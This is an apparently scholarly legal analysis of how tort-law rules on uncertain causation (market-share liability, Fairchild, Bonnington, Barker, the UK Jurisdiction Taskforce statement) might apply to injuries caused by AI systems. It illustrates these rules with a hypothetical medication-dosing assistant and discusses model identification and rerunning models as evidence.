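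Incident data would avoid that count but introduce a serious bias. Suppose a hosted model and an open-weight model each cause 100 injuries. Investigators identify the model in 80 of the hosted cases, because the developer has logs, but in only 20 of the open-weight cases. If a court used the identified cases to divide liability for the unidentified ones, the hosted model's share would be 80%, although it caused only 20 of those 100 injuries. Tracing every recovered gun would leave a similar bias in firearm data if criminals are better at disposing of some guns than others.

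Even accurate shares would not help a victim in every case, because courts generally require her to show that every possible maker in the group was at fault. If only the third gene-editing developer was careless, she must still prove that her clinic used its program. The *Restatement* sees some appeal in adjusting shares for risk but doubts that it is worth the administrative cost.

### How often the model is really unknown

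The victim can usually find out which model was involved, as in the chatbot suits. Victims are more likely to be unable to identify the model when a stranger used it, as in a cyberattack or a scam with a cloned voice, or when the harm appears long after the records are gone.

Technical evidence can sometimes identify the maker. A developer can watermark its model's output by slightly biasing the choice of words or pixels in a secret pattern that a detector can recognise. The developer has to do this in advance, and heavy editing can weaken the pattern. People who run open-weight models themselves can often remove the watermark. Fingerprinting compares an output with patterns typical of known models, such as phrases that appear often in their output. It needs no cooperation from the developer but is harder with short texts or fine-tuned models.

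Such a test does not have to be very accurate to change the legal position. Suppose the injured patient still has a report that the gene-editing program wrote. A fingerprint test identifies the right program 70% of the time and picks each of the wrong ones 15% of the time. Before the test, the probabilities are 43%, 21% and 36%. If the test points to the third program, its probability rises to:

(0.36 × 0.70) / (0.36 × 0.70 + 0.43 × 0.15 + 0.21 × 0.15) ≈ 72%

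The patient can then identify the program under the ordinary "more likely than not" standard and no longer needs market shares. In this example, this is true whichever program the test picks. A defendant would probably challenge the error rates, especially if the researchers had not tested the method on similar reports.

A victim could also argue that the developer should have made its model traceable. Sindell blamed the DES companies for the missing evidence, but the court found that the main cause was the passage of time. It contrasted her case with *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel*, in which two people drowned in a motel pool and there was no witness because the motel had not provided a lifeguard. An AI developer that could easily have logged or watermarked its outputs is more like the motel, because its own omission may be the reason the victim cannot identify the model.

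Treating untraceability as a breach would still leave two difficulties. A missing watermark does not usually cause the injury, so the victim would have to show that the risk of being traced would have deterred the person who misused the model. And if several developers left out watermarks, she would not know which of them to sue. The omission would be a better reason to shift the burden of proof to the developers than to hold any one of them liable for the whole loss.

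### Sharing liability along one supply chain

Market share estimates the probability that a firm supplied the product, so it is a sensible way to compare rivals but not to divide responsibility within a supply chain. In the original dosing example, the patient already knows which firms worked on the assistant. A 60% share of the market for general-purpose models would not make it 60% likely that A's carelessness caused the overdose. Rostron accepts that proportional shares do not resolve this kind of causal uncertainty.

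The rule could still help with one link in the supply chain. If B had switched between two developers' base models without keeping a record, a court could set each developer's share of liability by how often B used its model, even if the developers' shares of the national market were very different.

Beckers and Teubner (2023), in *Responsibility for Algorithmic Misconduct*, adapt market-share liability to firms and people whose work is combined. Their example is a fictional version of the Panama Papers investigation, in which journalists and software analyse a huge leak of documents and wrongly accuse someone of misconduct. The software works as intended, the journalists check its output properly, and nobody can identify an individual wrongful act. Beckers and Teubner would attribute the mistake to the journalists and the software as a group. Under "network-share liability", the members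 of the network behind that group would then each pay a share based on their economic benefit and degree of control.

The victim would normally sue the producer at the centre of the network, which could then recover from the others. This spares her from proving each member's contribution, but a court would still have to calculate the shares, and the article gives no formula for combining benefit and control. If A earns most of the revenue from the dosing assistant but B makes most of the decisions about its design, it is unclear which should pay more. The rule would apply only when nobody can attribute the decision to either the human or the algorithm, so it might not cover an overdose that clearly began with the software.

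Hilbert proposes a model based on Superfund, the American programme that makes polluters pay to clean up toxic sites. Unless it showed otherwise, each firm in the AI supply chain would be liable for a share based on how far its deliberate choices shaped the harmful output. For the overdosed patient, the shift in the burden of proof matters more than the shares, since A and B are better able to test what their own mistakes changed. But the analogy could lead to a harsher rule than Hilbert describes, because American courts often hold a Superfund polluter liable for the entire clean-up unless it proves a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

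Compensation funds go further, because the victim does not have to identify a responsible firm. Beckers and Teubner would use one when many algorithms interact, as in the 2010 "flash crash" on the US stock market. Much of the damage seems to have come from similar trading programs reacting to one another faster than anyone could intervene, although prosecutors blamed a trader who had allegedly placed fake orders to mislead other programs. Under the proposal, firms that make or use trading algorithms would pay a small fee based on their market share. Investors could claim only if the interacting algorithms had broken the law or market rules, so ordinary trading losses would not be covered. A regulator could also order firms to slow their algorithms down.

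In this scheme, market share determines who finances the fund, so it need not measure the probability that any one firm caused the loss. Hilbert points to two similar existing funds, one financed by a tax on each vaccine dose and the other by nuclear operators. The vaccine fund makes about 60% of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

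## Liability for raising a risk or contributing to a harm

English courts have two rules for people who cannot prove that a particular defendant's breach was a but-for cause of their injury. Material contribution to damage applies when several causes produced the harm together, and material increase in risk applies when science cannot identify the cause. Both rules began with workers exposed to dangerous dust, and lawyers often confuse them. The difference matters to the overdosed patient if she cannot show that any one firm's carelessness changed what the dosing assistant proposed.

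### Causes that combine

In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker developed pneumoconiosis, a lung disease, from silica dust. As Charles and Turton (2021) explain in *Material Contribution*, most of the dust came from pneumatic hammers, and the employer was not at fault for that dust because no known equipment could have removed it. The rest came from swing grinders whose extraction system the employer had failed to maintain.

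Wardlaw could not show that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, still held the employer liable because all the dust had acted together and the grinder dust had contributed more than trivially to the disease.

He did have to prove that the grinder dust had harmed him. In *Rehman* (2026), the High Court struck out claims over the deaths of 23 care-home residents from Covid-19. The families argued that poor infection control had put more virus into the air, but accepted that they could not show any of the extra particles had infected their relatives. According to CMS's *Rehman & Others v Secretary of State for Health and Social Care*, the judge concluded that they had shown a contribution to the risk of infection and not to the infection itself.

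Some AI harms build up gradually, as Wardlaw's disease did. Suppose the assistant recommends slightly too much blood thinner every day for a week, and the patient bleeds as the drug accumulates. Part of the excess comes from a rounding fault in A's model and part from D's bad records. Both parts were in her blood, so she could rely on *Bonnington*. A single tenfold overdose is harder to fit under *Bonnington*, because D's records either changed that one number or did not.

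A defendant that materially contributes to an indivisible injury is liable for all of it. An injury is indivisible if a court cannot split it into parts with separate causes. The Court of Appeal confirmed this rule in *Holmes v Poeton* (2023), according to the law reporter ICLR. The claimant still lost, because the evidence did not show that an industrial solvent had contributed to his Parkinson's disease. The court rejected a 2010 ruling that had confined the rule to divisible diseases, and CMS's *Causation of indivisible diseases* predicted that the Supreme Court would eventually have to settle the point. In 2025 the Court of Appeal stressed that the rule has narrow limits and does not replace the but-for test, as LexisNexis reports in *Zgonec-Rozej v Pereira* (2025).

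### A cause that science cannot identify

In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords decided three appeals together. Each concerned a man who had worked with asbestos for more than one employer and developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Lord Bingham, the senior judge, reduced the cases to one question about a man with two successive employers. Both had carelessly let him inhale asbestos dust, and nothing outside his work was a plausible cause. Because of the limits of science, he could not prove whether the dust from one job, the other or both had made him ill.

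More asbestos makes mesothelioma more likely but not more severe, whereas more silica dust makes pneumoconiosis worse. ICLR's *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services Ltd and others* (2002) records that a single fibre was as likely to have triggered the disease as many. The men therefore could not show that each employer's dust had contributed to the disease, so they could not rely on *Bonnington*. They also failed the but-for test, because a man exposed equally by two employers could not show that either was more likely than not to be responsible. The Court of Appeal had rejected all three claims for this reason, although a man with only one careless employer would have won.

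The House of Lords unanimously reversed. It held that it was enough to prove that an employer's breach had materially increased the risk of the disease. The judges accepted that an employer might then pay for a cancer it had not caused, but, according to CMS's *House of Lords asbestos judgment marks significant development*, they regarded this as the least unjust outcome.

They relied on *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), which is closer to the AI problem in one respect, because the employer's breach was the omission of a safeguard, much like a fine-tuner's failure to test its product. McGhee worked in hot brick kilns for a single employer, which provided no showers, so he cycled home covered in dust. He developed dermatitis. Doctors could say that showers would have reduced the risk, but not that they would have prevented the disease.

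The judges in *Fairchild* tried to keep the exception narrow. Lord Bingham said that his opinion applied to cases that met all the listed conditions and "to no other case", as 2TG's *Causal uncertainty in PI claims* (2022) notes. Lord Rodger required that proof be impossible, not merely difficult, and that any other possible source of the injury had worked in the same or a similar way.

The Supreme Court, which replaced the House of Lords as the UK's highest court in 2009, applied the exception to a very small risk in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011). Enid Costello worked in a factory office, where asbestos dust raised her risk of mesothelioma by 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general environment. The probability that the factory's dust caused her disease was therefore about 15% (0.18 / 1.18). Her employer argued that it should be liable only if it had more than doubled her risk. The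 court disagreed, and her estate recovered in full.

### Several different possible causes

*Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988) shows what the requirement of a similar mechanism excludes. A doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave misleading readings and staff gave him too much oxygen. The baby became almost blind. Excess oxygen can cause this kind of blindness, but so can four other conditions common in premature babies, and he had all four. The House of Lords held that adding excess oxygen to the list of possible causes did not prove that it caused the blindness, and ordered a new trial.

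The overdosed patient would face the same objection if an undiagnosed ulcer or a fall could have caused her bleeding. She would have to show more than that the overdose had made bleeding more likely.

If the overdose clearly caused the bleeding, the uncertainty is about why the assistant proposed that dose. The patient could argue that A's flaw and D's bad records worked in the same way, since both produced a misplaced decimal point in the same program. A and D would reply that a flaw in training and an error in a clerk's record are different mechanisms, even if they lead to the same number. They could add that the patient's approach would treat all five possible causes in *Wilsher* as alike because they affected the same eyes. Her argument is strongest when a breach makes an existing kind of error more frequent, as more asbestos dust adds to the dust already there.

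### A share or the whole

*Fairchild* left open how much each employer had to pay. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), one of the men had worked with asbestos for two companies and later for himself. The House of Lords held that each employer should pay only in proportion to the risk it had created. The majority reasoned that if an employer is liable for creating a risk and not for proven harm, the size of the risk should limit the payment.

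This left many victims without full compensation, because former employers and their insurers had often disappeared. Parliament responded within three months with the Compensation Act 2006. Section 3 makes each responsible employer liable for the whole loss, but only in mesothelioma cases. An employer that pays can seek contributions from the others.

In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), the Court of Appeal applied *Fairchild* to lung cancer but divided the damages as in *Barker*. James Heneghan had died of the disease after working with asbestos for many employers, and *Fairchild* applied because scientists could not identify whose asbestos was responsible. His family sued six of the employers, which together accounted for 35.2% of his exposure. On a £100,000 loss, the six would owe £35,200 between them. If he had died of mesothelioma, the family could have collected the full £100,000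 from any one of them.

No statute makes a firm liable for the whole of an AI harm because it raised the risk of that harm, so a court that extended *Fairchild* to AI would probably follow *Barker* and hold each firm liable only in proportion to the risk it created.

### A fine-tuner that raises the error rate

Suppose B's careless fine-tuning, rather than A's breach, raises the rate of dangerous doses from 2 to 3 per 1,000. The probability that the breach caused a particular error is again one third, so the claim fails the but-for test. But B's breach raises the risk by 50%, far more than the 18% increase in *Sienkiewicz*.

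Three patients are injured for every 1,000 proposals, and one of them would have been safe if B had taken care. If each patient loses £900,000, B has caused £900,000 of harm. The table shows what B would pay under each rule.

| Rule | To each patient | To all three |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | £0 | £0 |
| *Fairchild* with *Barker* shares | £300,000 | £900,000 |
| *Fairchild* with liability for the whole | £900,000 | £2,700,000 |

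Under *Barker*, B pays the right total, but each patient still bears £600,000 unless someone else wrongfully created the rest of the risk. If A's carelessness caused one of the other two errors, A also owes each patient £300,000. Perhaps no reasonable precaution would have prevented the last error.

Dividing the risk is harder when breaches interact. Suppose the third error occurs only when B's training settings are combined with D's faulty records. Correcting either mistake would reduce the rate from 3 to 2. Measured separately, B and D would each be responsible for a third of the risk and owe £300,000. But correcting both mistakes would also prevent only one error in three, so together they should owe £300,000, not £600,000. *Barker* gives a court little help with this because asbestos exposures from successive jobs can be added up.

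The judge in *Rehman* also worried that extending *Fairchild* could make a care home liable for every later infection after one small lapse. A fine-tuner that supplies hundreds of hospitals could raise a similar concern about every dosing error. Limiting its liability to *Barker* shares would largely resolve this concern, because its total liability would match the additional harm. But it would still have to pay to defend claims from patients it had not injured.

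### What the Taskforce concluded

The UKJT published its non-binding statement on AI harms on 7 July 2026, after a consultation in January and February. Courts will probably give it weight. The Taskforce's chairman, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is the senior civil judge in England and Wales, and English judges have adopted its earlier work on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?*. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that the team had deliberately avoided saying what the law ought to be. He thought the causation gap was more theoretical than real, though certainty might have to wait for decided cases.

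The statement is cautious about *Fairchild*. It says a court might approach causation differently if the "black box" nature of AI makes it scientifically impossible to show what would otherwise have happened, as Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI*. It also acknowledges that courts have not used *Fairchild* outside personal injury, although some people argue that they should, according to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*. The overdosed patient's claim would be for personal injury, but a claim for money lost because of a trading agent would not.

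The final version added a passage on material contribution to damage, but lawyers have summarised its conditions differently. Mills & Reeve describe a harm that "would have occurred in any event". Mandagere says the principle applies only if there are several wrongdoers and the harm would not have happened without their combined actions. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) describes a harm for which no single contribution was necessary or sufficient.

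These descriptions are compatible if "in any event" means "even without any one wrongdoer's contribution". Suppose A, B and D each introduce a fault, and the assistant proposes the wrong dose whenever at least two of the three are present. Removing one fault changes nothing, so no firm's fault is a but-for cause. With none of the faults, the patient would have been safe, and each firm could be liable for materially contributing. If the right dose was so unclear that a carefully built assistant would have made the same mistake, Mandagere's version would defeat the patient's claim, while a literal reading of Mills & Reeve's might not. Mandagere's version is the safer guide for AI claims, but it is narrower than *Bonnington*, where there was only one wrongdoer and much of the dust was nobody's fault.

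Mishcon de Reya and Mills & Reeve both report that the Supreme Court recently endorsed the principle more generally, but neither names the case. They probably mean *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance* (2021), which concerned business losses during the pandemic. The court imagined twenty people pushing a bus over a cliff when thirteen or fourteen would have been enough. No one person's push was necessary or sufficient, yet it seemed right to call each one a cause. If they do mean this case, it supports the principle but does not settle its limits in negligence, because the court was interpreting insurance policies.

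### Running the model again

The best objection to applying *Fairchild* to AI is that a model can often be rerun. No one could repeat Arthur Fairchild's working life without one employer's asbestos to see whether he would still have fallen ill. But an expert may be able to give the assistant the same patient's record again, with B's fine-tuning removed or a missing safeguard restored. The Taskforce has experiments of this kind in mind. They do not require anyone to understand the model's internal reasoning, just as a drug trial can show that a drug works before anyone knows how.

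If B omitted a maximum-dose check, an expert can apply one to the recorded proposal and see whether it blocks the dose. Removing the fine-tuning is less informative because it removes B's careful work along with its mistakes. The proper comparison is with a version that B fine-tuned carefully.

Rerunning the system on the patient's own record can also replace the average error rate with one specific to her case. Suppose B's version gives the wrong dose in 900 of 1,000 runs on her record, and a corrected version does so in 50. The probability that B's breach caused the error is (900 − 50) / 900, or about 94%, so she wins under the ordinary test. For another patient the figures might be 900 and 880, which gives about 2%. Both patients' errors could be included in the average of 3 in 1,000. If nobody ran the experiment, a court applying *Fairchild* would treat the two patients alike.

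Smaller differences take more runs to detect. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing error rates of 2 and 3 in 1,000 at the usual 5% significance level, an expert would need roughly 40,000 runs of each version. That number would be large for a medical trial but may be feasible for software.

A model may give different outputs for identical inputs. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab asked one model the same question 1,000 times, with its deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The computer processed requests in batches, and changes in batch size altered tiny rounding errors in the calculations. After the researchers rewrote those calculations, all 1,000 answers matched. A firm can use this method to make future outputs repeatable, but not to find out which batch an old request was in.

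If the developer deliberately uses randomness, an expert would ideally keep the same random draws and change only the alleged mistake. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi et al., 2024) describes a similar method, which reuses the random draws behind an answer to estimate what the model would have written if part of the text had been different. Without a record of those draws, the expert can usually offer only a probability.

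Other obstacles are more practical:

- The hospital or B may not have kept the exact record, instructions and settings that the assistant received.
- A may have withdrawn the model version. Withdrawal need not mean deletion, and Anthropic promised in 2025 to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists.
- A or B may refuse access until a court orders it, and an outside expert may lack the equipment to run the system.
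- An agent may have acted on live websites or exchanged messages with people, whose responses nobody can replay.

A rerun also cannot show whether a pharmacist would have noticed the error, but courts already decide questions like that from testimony about what people normally do.

### When the evidence is missing

These obstacles do not necessarily bring the patient within the *Fairchild* exception. In *Rehman*, the families had incomplete records and no test results, but the judge held that they lacked evidence, not that causation was scientifically impossible to prove. Covid-19 infections could sometimes be traced by ordinary means, so the exception was unavailable even to families who could not trace theirs. An AI firm would make the same argument if a log had been lost.

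The patient has a stronger argument for applying *Fairchild* when her claim concerns the training of A's underlying model. Even if someone paid to train a replacement carefully, the result would show only what that replacement would have done, not what A's own model would have done if A had trained it carefully. A would reply that cheaper experiments, using smaller models or partial retraining, can provide some evidence. *Rehman* suggests that a court would want an explanation of why those experiments could not work for this kind of claim before relaxing the rule.

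The Taskforce points to a different solution for gaps in the evidence that a defendant created. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), a seaman claimed that noise on ships had damaged his hearing, and his employer had failed to measure the noise. The Court of Appeal held that if a defendant's breach made the facts hard to prove, a judge should view the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce would consider this approach where an application developer should have ensured that a system recorded its inputs but did not.

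Suppose B should have kept the assistant's inputs but failed to. The patient's expert reconstructs them as well as possible and estimates a 60% probability that B's carelessness caused the overdose, while B's expert estimates 25%. The judge could prefer the patient's estimate because B is responsible for the uncertainty, and the patient would then recover her full loss, not a *Barker* share. She would still need some evidence that supports a figure above 50%. If the hospital lost the inputs, the principle would not help her against B.
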